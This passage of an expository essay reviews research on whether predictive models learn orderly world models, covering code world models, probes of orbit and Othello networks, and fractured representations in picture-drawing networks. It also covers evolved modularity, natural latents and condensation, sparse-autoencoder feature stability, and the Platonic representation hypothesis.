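The longer model was therefore better, but someone choosing by a simple count of bits might have rejected it. If each line takes 50 bits, the additional code takes about 195,000. The systems learned initially from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, so the code would have to save at least 195 bits a frame to make up for its length. This shows that a learner with little data may do better by keeping many small rules than by looking for the shortest total. It doesn't count against the shortest adequate program, since WorldCoder's program was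 not adequate.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues consider a single program for the whole world impossible to find in practice, even for Atari games. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) similarly reports that a language model with seven billion weights could write accurate world models as single programs, but failed once there were more than about eight interacting rules.

Stronger language models have done much better. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) tested a system called *OPINE-World* on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The system writes a world model in Python as it plays and revises the code whenever a prediction fails. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it completed 21 of the 25 public games and scored 84.3% on a measure that compares its efficiency with human players', while GPT-5.5 alone scored 0.5%. Wyeth's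 doubts about program induction are therefore less convincing for small, deterministic worlds than they were in 2025.

Courtis and colleagues also compared ways of organising the code for one of the games, giving each version the same evidence. Requiring a separate set of rules for each type of object led to the worst predictions. The best programs kept a separate record of each object but handled interactions in shared code, because many effects did not belong to any single object. The modular induction essay anticipated this difficulty by setting no limit on the inputs needed for strongly interacting lumps.

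The system also kept notes in ordinary English about uncertain rules, unanswered questions and abandoned explanations. Without them, it needed more actions and more rounds of rewriting to clear a level. The notes lengthen the description, but they help the language model revise the code. The model learned from human writing, so its code and notes use human concepts from the start. Their readability is therefore not evidence that compression alone would produce those concepts.

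## Does a network that predicts well contain an orderly model of the world?

Most systems that predict well are neural networks rather than programs that a person could read. If such a network has a world model, it is somewhere in millions or billions of weights, and good predictions alone do not prove that it exists. Researchers can try to read the state of the world from the network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it runs. They can also adapt the network to a new task that depends on the same state and measure how well it performs. The two methods have produced very different results, even for networks trained on the same game.

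### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses and could predict where each planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The same law applies to problems that don't involve orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler has also learned Newton's mechanics.

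They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position in each sequence. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that every planet stays where it is.

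They then trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet instead of its position. For our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with about 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits numbers, to find the law implied by the network's predictions. They did this for five samples.

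| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five laws do not depend on distance. The details of the formulas mean little, because the search could use only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and inverses, and it returns a formula even when no sensible one fits. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when a simple method with access to the true masses and positions made the predictions, and this comparison is more informative than the details of the formulas.

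One possible explanation for the network's failure is that a planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two correct forces from every test orbit in the extra training. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the results were nearly the same.

Their more general test, the inductive bias probe, uses many functions of the true state instead of force alone. A learner with only a few examples has to guess the rest, and its inductive bias is the kind of guess it tends to make. They made 100 small data sets, each with outputs calculated from the state by a different simple function, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the copies extrapolated from the state, they would give similar outputs for orbits in similar states. They often gave different outputs for similar states and similar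 outputs for very different ones.

Keyon Vafa and others had found a related problem in 2024 with networks trained on directions for taxi trips in New York. The networks' directions were nearly always valid, but the street map they implied contained impossible roads, and the networks did much worse when they had to take detours.

### Kepler's description or Newton's?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in *From Kepler to Newton*, starting with how the network received positions. The orbit data divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the network began training with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. After training, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from the tokens' embeddings still explained only 86% of its variance. In these estimates, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clumps. The network predicted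 positions so accurately that it may have held better information about them in some other form, but these embeddings are a poor starting point for calculating distances and forces.

They then trained their own networks on a simpler problem, a single planet orbiting a sun of fixed mass. These networks received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added to the past positions during training to teach them to recover from small errors. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. The table shows how much of the variance in each quantity a linear probe (a weighted sum of the network's activations) could explain.

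| Past positions available | Force | Shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The network given a long history of positions seemed to fit an ellipse and continue along it, while the one given two positions computed the force. The first network predicted more accurately, so choosing the better predictor would have meant choosing Kepler's description over Newton's.

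A little algebra explains why the short history has this effect. For a small time step, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A network given two positions can compute the first two terms with simple arithmetic. It then only has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Restricting the network to two positions therefore comes close to building Newton's law into it. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes and did not repeat the test of adapting the network to new tasks, so their result does not show that the network would use the force in other tasks.

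The orbits in the simulation by Vafa and colleagues did not favor Newton's account over Kepler's. The planets did not affect one another, and the program found their paths by solving Kepler's equation. Ellipses describe such orbits completely, so adding a law of force would not save any bits. Even an ideal compressor might have used Kepler's account. If the planets pulled noticeably on one another, their paths would depart from ellipses, and the law of force would shorten the record by predicting the departures.

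### The board inside an Othello network

In the board game Othello, placing a disc flips every line of opposing discs trapped between it and another of the player's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board, and it learned to continue games with legal moves. To test whether the model represented the board internally, they trained a separate small network, or probe, for each of the 64 squares. The probes predicted with high accuracy whether each square was black, white or empty, using only the model's activations.

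A probe can pick up information that the model itself never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations to match a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the internal board affects the model's output, which is much stronger evidence than a successful probe.

Linear probes had done poorly in that study, partly because the researchers trained them to identify discs as black or white. The model predicts both players' moves in turn, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes became accurate by the fourth layer once they used the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple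 Transformers* (2023) reports that they work even on a network with a single layer. Someone who probed only for black and white could have wrongly concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the finding to seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and claims more direct evidence that they learn the layout of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises OthelloGPT's method as updating an internal board and then using it to find legal moves.

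A world model needs both a state and rules for updating it, and although this model's board state is orderly, its update rules are not. A person needs only one rule about trapped lines, which applies to every square and direction. A 2024 analysis found that the model instead uses a large collection of local rules. One is roughly that if somebody has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent.

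Vafa and colleagues also applied their inductive bias probe to Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained copies of a network on a few labelled games. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that extrapolates from the board should give those games the same label. It should also tend to give different boards different labels. On scales where 1 is perfect, the transformer with prior training on Othello scored 0.70 for matching labels on the same board and 0.62 for different labels on different boards. A transformer with no prior training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

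The trained networks seemed to group boards by which moves were legal. When the researchers trained one to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the true one. We would expect this from training that rewards only predicting moves, since details that do not affect the next move matter less. This lossy compression suits the original task but may discard details that another task needs.

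The earlier evidence still holds despite these scores. With random labels, two boards that differ by one disc may get opposite labels, so a network that represents the board accurately could score lower because it treats similar boards alike. Training on Othello also helped on more natural tasks. The transformer with this training judged which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The internal board is therefore useful beyond predicting moves, even though the network does not use it consistently when it has few examples.

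### Two networks that draw the same skull

An Othello network has too many possible inputs for anyone to check them all. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to view completely. Each network receives the position of one pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture. Each neuron's activations also form a picture, which shows what that neuron contributes.

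One study compared two networks that draw almost exactly the same skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose which ones to breed. The software altered and combined the networks behind the chosen pictures, starting with small networks and occasionally adding neurons and connections. No one gave the software a skull as a target. Left-right symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36 of the skull's ancestry, something like a face appeared later, and the skull came after that.

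To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the first in a standard layered form and replaced its weights with random ones. They then trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the finished picture.

The Picbreeder skull network forms symmetrical patterns early and builds the whole skull from only 24 distinct patterns. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or close one eye. The trained skull network does not encode the two sides as symmetrical until its last layer, and changing any of its weights distorts the picture in a meaningless way. In a Picbreeder network that draws an apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained apple network, weights that change the size of the apple also change its stem.

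Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because features that ought to be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, which is close to what "modular" means here.

The trained network might have had orderly parts spread across combinations of neurons, which examining one neuron at a time would miss. To check, the researchers redrew the patterns along each layer's main directions of variation, but this made them only slightly more orderly. They also changed many weights together in random directions. The Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways, while the trained network's skull still became distorted. Replacing the network's unusual activation functions with standard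 ones did not remove the disorder.

The comparison is convincing evidence that networks with identical output can be organised very differently inside, but it covers only three pictures. It also doesn't show that evolution finds readable parts without human help. Picbreeder's visitors chose among altered versions of a picture, guided partly by their ideas about things like mouths and stems, so a network whose small changes gave interesting results had a better chance of leaving descendants.

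Gradient descent is probably not the only cause of the disorder. In a 2011 study, Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary method without human visitors and gave it a finished picture to reproduce. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Optimizing directly for a fixed target may therefore cause much of the disorder, whichever method adjusts the weights.

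It is harder to tell how far this applies to language models. GPT-3 could add pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, as though it had separate procedures for adding different things. GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues point out that correct answers do not show whether a model has merged its procedures or just covered more cases with separate ones. They also cite an analysis that found a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule for adding a number near 40 to one near 50.

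### Can gradient descent find the orderly version?

Two later studies suggest that it can, at least for small pictures. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks and looked for pairs of neurons in the same layer that produced nearly identical patterns. They removed one neuron from each pair, trained the rest a little more, and repeated the process. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining patterns were clearer and more symmetrical.

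Three other pruning methods left the same number of weights but scored zero on the researchers' measure of organisation, so size alone did not produce this effect. Each picture also had a best number of layers, and the score fell quickly with more or fewer. Pictures that the PNG format compressed poorly tended to need more layers, though with a lot of scatter.

The measure is the share of weights that can change slightly while an image-reading AI model still recognises the object. A weight with almost no effect on the picture would count towards this share, so a high score does not guarantee a separate control for the jaw. The method also worked less well on scenes with busy backgrounds.

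*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) made compression part of the training. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley worked on both this paper and the skull study. The method adds a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses the main network's activations and then rebuilds them. In one version, it reduces each neuron's pattern, a picture of 65,536 pixels, to two numbers. Training penalizes the main network for patterns that the autoencoder cannot rebuild, which favors regular patterns because they are easier to rebuild.

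With this penalty, some networks trained to draw a butterfly developed much more regular and symmetrical patterns, though they drew its small body slightly worse. The result depended on the random starting weights, and the researchers judged the patterns by eye.

They also tested the compressibility penalty on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. A small transformer trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems usually memorises that half first and learns to solve the other half much later. With a standard penalty on large weights, a typical run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen problems. Adding the compressibility penalty to the network's attention reduced this to 8,000 steps.

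Each of those steps takes more computing, so the real saving is smaller than the reduction in steps. In some versions, an autoencoder with fixed random weights also helped, so part of the benefit may come from the narrow channel rather than from anything the autoencoder learns. Even so, the experiment is direct evidence that pressure to compress a network's internal patterns, as well as its data, can help it find a general rule.

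### Changing goals and costly connections

Biologists had already asked why evolution produces modules, since a tangled network can do a fixed job just as well. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005 that changing goals are one reason. They evolved logic circuits whose goal alternated between two tasks. Both tasks involved checking whether the inputs in each of two pairs differed. In the first task, the circuit had to output true only if both pairs differed, and in the second, if at least one did. Circuits with a fixed goal became tangled, while circuits with alternating goals developed a separate module for each check and could switch tasks after a few changes.

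The same pressure can be expressed as description length. Suppose each of the two checks takes 40 bits to describe and the part that combines them takes 10, so a modular circuit for one task takes 90 bits. A tangled circuit for the same task might take only 80. A second task that uses the same checks needs only a new combining part, so the modular design takes 100 bits for both tasks, while two unrelated tangled circuits of that size take 160. Compression can therefore favour a tangled circuit for one task but reusable parts for several.

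Modules can also evolve when the goal stays the same, if selection penalises connections. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012), Jeff Clune and colleagues evolved small networks that had to recognise objects on the left and right sides of a simulated retina. They selected some networks only for performance, and others also for short connections. The networks selected for both became more modular and performed better. The benefit remained when they penalised the number of connections instead of their length, and when they mixed the inputs for the two sides in space.

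The modular networks also adapted faster. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) reports that when the task switched between finding an object on either side and finding one on both sides, the modular networks needed 12 generations to adapt and the others needed 222. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that a connection cost also led networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy. Networks without the cost did not, even when the task was hierarchical. Hierarchy improved adaptation even after the researchers allowed for the effect of modularity.

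All of these networks were tiny compared with a language model. Some large models have a built-in division of labour called a "mixture of experts", which sends each input to a few of many subnetworks. Kumar and colleagues think this could separate different abilities, but could equally make several subnetworks learn the same principle independently.

### Only half of the sum

Training on prediction error reduces only one part of the minimum description length sum, L(D|H), the length of the data given the model. A connection cost resembles the other part, L(H), the length of the model. In a network of 1,000 neurons, it takes about 20 bits to identify the two neurons a connection joins, plus more bits to record its weight, so removing connections shortens the model. The orbit, Othello and skull networks learned mainly from prediction error, with at most a mild penalty on large weights.

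So their disorder is evidence about current training methods, not about the shortest description. The trained skull network is probably far from the shortest, since it builds the two sides separately when one set of instructions could build both. If so, minimising the full sum would have removed at least that fracture, but no one knows how to do this for a large network.

Kumar and colleagues argue that even the best compression would not be enough. A single still picture of a skull contains no information about how jaws open, so the shortest network that draws it does not need a separate control for the jaw. If the data included many skulls with their mouths open by different amounts, storing one number for the jaw would save bits on every picture. The Picbreeder network had such a control without any such collection. The control could have come from the long series of earlier pictures and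 the people who chose among them, but a compressor that receives only the finished skull has neither.

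## Would two good modellers of the same world arrive at the same concepts?

Two networks can draw the same skull even though their internal parts have almost nothing in common. Anyone who hopes to find the concept "diamond" in an AI's world model needs a reason to expect its concepts to match ours more closely. But people often agree on a new concept after a single example, and in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, John Wentworth and David Lorell ask how this is possible.

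The customer and the bartender in their story both predict by Solomonoff induction. The customer, in a foreign country, points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points to a drawing on the menu to check, then brings a drink that matches what the customer expected. This could easily have gone wrong. If the bartender sorted drinks by alcohol content and the customer sorted them by colour, a request for a blue drink might produce a pink one. They cannot exchange enough examples to learn each other's categories from scratch. The puzzle is about the parts inside the shortest program, so the usual theory of description length does not help, because it treats that program as a black box.

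### Two conditions for a shared concept

Wentworth and Lorell's answer is the natural latent, a latent variable that meets two conditions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define them for a set of observations X₁, …, Xₙ and a latent variable Λ:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, the observations tell us nothing more about one another.
- Redundancy: any single observation is enough to work out Λ, so the remaining uncertainty H(Λ|Xᵢ) is zero, or close to it, for every i.

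Temperature is their standard example. In a sealed container of gas at equilibrium, we can find the temperature of all the gas by measuring any reasonably large region. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in a distant region from the positions and speeds of those in the region we measured.

A latent variable can satisfy mediation by recording everything, or redundancy by recording nothing, but satisfying both leaves very little choice. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, and Bob's latent variable satisfies mediation. Bob's variable must then contain everything the two observations share. If Alice can work out her variable from either observation alone, its contents are part of what the observations share, so Bob's variable determines hers. If both variables satisfy both conditions, each determines the other.

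No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either observation as his latent variable, since each trivially accounts for whatever it shares with the other. Alice's variable is therefore guaranteed to follow from Bob's only if it follows from each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The result also allows for small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails won each batch. The two winners rarely differ unless the coin is nearly fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the first. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first winner to within about 0.12 bits.

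Many correlated things have no natural latent. The heights of two sisters are related through their genes and upbringing, but we can't work out the shared part from one sister's height. Larger observations sometimes solve this. We learn little about a loaded die's bias from one roll but nearly everything from 500, so the bias is close to a natural latent for two batches of 500 rolls.

### Back to the bar

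The bar version replaces probabilities with program lengths. A string is a natural latent for several drinks if it is part of a nearly shortest description of all of them together, and of each one separately. In both cases, the rest of the description covers whatever is particular to each drink. If the customer and the bartender each find such a string, a short program can turn either string into the other.

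This is enough in a bar that serves only vodka. The bartender makes a new drink by combining the shared description with new incidental details, and the customer finds that it fits their own description of vodka. If the bar serves several kinds of drink, the bartender and customer first have to sort them into groups whose members share a natural latent and have nothing in common with drinks in other groups. If such a grouping exists, it is unique, because two drinks belong in the same group exactly when they are related.

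That condition is hard to meet in a real bar, where every drink is a liquid in some kind of container. Wentworth and Lorell therefore measure all the descriptions relative to the parties' shared background knowledge. They guess that natural latents also organise this knowledge, which would let the two parties agree on what to take for granted. The argument also assumes that both parties already divide the scene into the same individual drinks, which Wentworth and Lorell admit is their most serious simplification. The argument therefore explains how two minds that already share a great deal can add one more concept.

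### Notebooks with tags

A natural latent contains the information that all the observations share. But much of what people know applies to only some things, like the storm damage that each pair of oaks shared in the imaginary forest. Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers information shared by any number of observations.

Demski's essay *Condensation* explains the theory with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The score is the total amount of text in the fetched notebooks, and lower is better. It does not count storage or any work the clerk does after fetching the notebooks.

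Suppose one notebook covers fluid mechanics and another covers population dynamics. Both subjects need differential equations. If a third notebook covers differential equations and has the tags of the other two, those two can leave that material out, and a visitor who asks about both subjects gets it once instead of twice.

An example shows how the score works. A fair coin flip decides the topic, animals or tools. Three more flips decide three words, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The whole message contains 4 bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word. A single word carries 2 bits, because it also reveals the topic. The table shows how many bits a clerk has to read to answer questions about one, two or three of the words.

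| Filing system | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit (entropy of the answer) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| One compressed file | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A separate notebook for each word | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 |
| Topic filed once, under all three words | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The compressed file is as short as possible, but the clerk has to read all 4 bits even for one word. Separate notebooks are ideal for single words but repeat the topic for every other question. Filing the topic in the wrong place causes less repetition, but the notebook for word 1 still needs its own copy. Only the last system reaches the limit for every question.

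In the forest, condensation avoids the choice between a tidy prototype and the shortest total description. It gives each pair's storm damage a notebook tagged with those two trees. A question about one oak then takes about as little reading as it would with the prototype, and a question about the whole forest takes about as little as it would with the shortest total description. A typical question needs only a small part of the information, a property that Demski's follow-up, *condensation and relevance*, calls local relevance.

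### When do two filing systems have to match?

A condensation is perfect if, for every possible set of questions, the amount the clerk reads equals the entropy of the answers. Each notebook is measured as if the reader already has every notebook that has all of its tags plus others, because the clerk always fetches those along with it.

Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same questions correspond to each other. If a notebook in one system is grouped with every notebook that has all its tags and more, the corresponding group in the other system determines everything in that group, and vice versa.

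Individual notebooks do not have to match. Suppose two clerks both file the topic under all three words. For the second word, one clerk records whether it is in the group "cat or hammer", and the other whether it is in the group "cat or saw". Either answer alone gives no information about the other. But once the topic is known, each answer determines the other, so the clerks agree about the word even though they divided up the information differently.

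Perfect condensation requires that any one of the answers a notebook helps with is enough to reconstruct the notebook, and that whatever two notebooks have in common comes from notebooks with more tags. The first requirement fails in our example if the topics are animals, with the words "cat" and "bat", and sport, with "bat" and "ball". A single word has an entropy of 1.5 bits, because "bat" could come from either topic, but reading the topic and the choice of word still takes 2 bits. The excess of half a bit is the uncertainty about the topic that remains after seeing the word. It falls to a quarter of a bit for two words and an eighth for three.

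An approximate version of the theorem covers systems like this, whose scores are close to the limit. The match is looser because information can leak into neighbouring notebooks, and recovering a concept from one system may require a somewhat larger collection in the other.

Natural latents and condensations can largely be converted into each other. We can turn a natural latent into a condensation by putting the latent in a notebook with every tag and the rest of each observation in a notebook of its own. This at most roughly doubles the error. In the other direction, we can combine all of a condensation's notebooks that have more than one tag to get a weaker kind of natural latent, which we can recover from all but one of the observations. It satisfies the full definition if nearly everything the observations share is common to all of them. The agreement result for natural latents is therefore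 a special case of the one for condensation.

### What the theory leaves out

Some data have no good condensation. One example is two fair coins and a third bit that records whether they differ. Any two of the three bits are independent, so they share no information that could go in a notebook, yet together they determine the third. If each bit has its own notebook, answering a question about all three means reading 3 bits, although the answer contains only 2 bits of information. If only the coins have notebooks, that question takes 2 bits, but a question about the third bit alone also takes 2, although its answer contains only 1.

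Very small pieces of information cause another problem. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random string in which 70% of the digits are ones. An ordinary compressor can store this string in about 0.88 bits per digit, but a notebook for one digit can't contain less than a whole bit. Grouping the digits would save space, but anyone who wanted only one digit would have to read the whole group. A proposed remedy is to have the top notebook assign probabilities to the contents of the others, and to measure those contents by their probability instead of their length. Most useful concepts are much larger than one bit, so this problem matters less than missing condensations.

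A more serious problem is that the theorem ignores how much computation it takes to translate between concepts. Suppose one modeller stores a random seed and another stores the longer string that a pseudorandom generator makes from it. Each almost always determines the other, so the theorem can count them as the same concept. But if one-way functions exist, nobody can efficiently recover the seed from the string. Two modellers could therefore have matching concepts in the theorem's sense but no practical way to translate them in both directions.

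*Condensation* also treats the rule for fetching notebooks as artificial. A clerk with an index could look up only what a question needs. If storage were still free, the best system would then store a separately compressed answer to every possible question, with no shared concepts. Demski suggests counting both storage and retrieval. That seems a better model of a mind, but the agreement theorem does not cover it.

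### A score for real networks

The theory defines a good filing system but gives no way to find one. In 2026 a researcher was apparently the first to try to calculate the score for concepts taken from neural networks.

The candidate concepts came from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of patterns by reconstructing another network's activations as sums of those patterns, using only a few for each input. Researchers call the patterns features, and hope that each has a recognisable meaning, such as "this text is about cooking". The experiment compared these features with principal components, which are the directions in which the activations vary most, and with random directions.

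A researcher has to decide how to tag each feature. In a small transformer trained on the three-word messages, a linear probe read the topic perfectly, but deleting the topic would have worsened the network's predictions of only the second and third words, because the network has to predict the first word before it can infer the topic. Tagging features by their effect on predictions would therefore give the topic the wrong tags, as in the fourth row of the table. The researcher instead tagged each feature with the words it had mutual information with, which gave the topic all three tags.

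The larger tests used 50,000 short sequences each. The score was the number of bits saved compared with storing every word separately.

| Data | What the words share | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial sequences | seven planted yes/no concepts | sparse autoencoder |
| Openings of children's stories | stock phrases | sparse autoencoder |
| Lists in which the first word returns | which of 50 words it is | principal components |

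In the artificial data, each planted concept was present 15% of the time. The sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the ideal score, and it scored best when each feature counted as "on" for the top 15% of inputs. The researcher ran the stories through a small transformer and GPT-2 small. On the stories, the autoencoder's most useful feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", and its advantage over principal components was smaller than on the artificial data.

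In the third test, GPT-2 small read five random words from a list of 50, followed by a repeat of the first. Identifying the first word takes 5.6 bits. The autoencoder's features stood for single words, such as "gym" or "pen", and each was on about 2% of the time, so four of them together carried only about 0.6 bits. Four principal components were each on for about 20% of the words and could carry up to 2.9 bits. With a list of only eight words, the advantage of principal components was smaller.

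So the method that best suits the structure of the data gets the best score. Sparse autoencoders suit rare yes/no facts but break up a choice among many options. In random stretches of web text, no method did noticeably better than storing the words separately, probably because nothing in such text depends on a word's position in the sample. The experiment shows that a sensible version of the score is computable. It did not test whether two systems with good scores contain the same concepts, which is what the agreement theorem is about.

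### The same network, read twice

To test the theorem, one could start by training two sparse autoencoders on the same network from different random initial weights. Other researchers have trained such pairs but did not calculate their condensation scores.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They conclude that the features are a useful way to break up the activations rather than a list of what the model really uses.

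A later study of a smaller model found more agreement. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders with about 16,000 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, and most features recurred either nearly every time (stable) or almost never (unstable). Removing many unstable features barely affected GPT-2's predictions, while removing far fewer stable ones did much more damage. Unstable features also tended to respond to fragments of spelling and punctuation, and stable ones more often to phrases and broader meanings.

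The unstable features differed from run to run, but they lay in a region of the activation space that recurred. This is a little like the clerks who divided the same information about a word differently. Matching features one to one may be too strict a test, and perhaps researchers should compare groups of features instead. But all 96 autoencoders had the same design and were trained on activations from the same network, so their agreement is weak evidence that minds that learned separately would also agree.

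### Do different networks converge?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader kind of agreement in 2024. Under their Platonic representation hypothesis, networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whether they learn from images, text or something else.

The main evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" comes from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, the paper lists the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly. It does the same for the captions with a language model, then counts how many items the two lists share. More capable language models shared more with the vision networks.

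*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. Several other studies from 2026 dispute how much the networks converge.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large networks can look alike by chance. Some measures of similarity rise with the number of neurons even when the data are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, which favours deeper networks because they have more layers to try. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions to measure how much similarity arises by chance. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a standard measure.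 When similarity was measured by shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which things are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

Even the share of neighbours in common depends on the size of the collection. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the collection from 1,024 to 15 million pictures, the overlap between the ten nearest images and the ten nearest captions fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. In a small collection, the nearest image and the nearest caption may both belong to the only other car. In a large one, the nearest image can show a car in the same pose while the nearest caption describes a car of the same make. Two vision networks, or two language models, still shared roughly 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections.

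When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between images and text stayed stable as the collection grew. The networks therefore agree on broad categories. Longer captions improved the finer agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail does not fully explain the difference. When the researchers ranked more recent language models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the upward trend did not continue.

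In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the agreement is not only local. They linked all the samples into one network with the smallest possible total length, and found that more capable models shared more of the links. Most of the agreement disappeared when they required the links' lengths to match closely.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute much of the dispute to some tests being stricter than others. The shortest set of links always joins each sample to its nearest neighbour, and these joins made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared, so You and colleagues' result mostly repeats the local result. Shi and colleagues also find that correcting for chance can remove a trend when the correction is applied to the best of many layers. With fixed layers, overall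 similarity still rose with language model size, so the question of global convergence remains open.

In this evidence, only the agreement on broad categories holds up in every test. That agreement is useful, because someone looking for cars or birds in an unfamiliar model may find them grouped in a familiar way. Agreement on finer structure is less dependable, which fits the poor match between language models' embeddings and people's judgements of which birds or furniture are typical. Koepke and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which agreement varied with how much information the two kinds of data shared, and in which networks trained only on three-dimensional shapes agreed less with others.

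It is harder to say that reality causes the agreement. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so two networks may agree because both learned from what people notice. Shared neighbours also do not show that either network has a separate part for each category, as the readable models in the modular induction essay would. These comparisons concern still images and text, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that convergence between models that predict the effects of actions is largely unexplored.

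### Diamonds and friendship

One conjecture is that very different kinds of minds will share the concept "diamond" but may not share "friendship". The theory of natural latents gives some support to the claim about diamond. Every visible chip of diamond has the same arrangement of carbon atoms, so a mind can learn the arrangement from one chip. After that, measuring the hardness of one stone adds almost nothing to its ability to predict the hardness of another. This holds for anyone who has to predict how solids behave, whatever their senses or instruments.

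"Friendship" meets both conditions less well. A shared meal or a kept secret is weak evidence of it, and two people who count as friends in one society may not in another. A long record of how two people treat each other could provide enough evidence, as 500 rolls do for a loaded die. But the agreement theorem applies only to modellers who want to answer the same questions. People need to know who will help them and whom they can trust. A mind that has never depended on anyone might classify the same behaviour differently and lose nothing by it.

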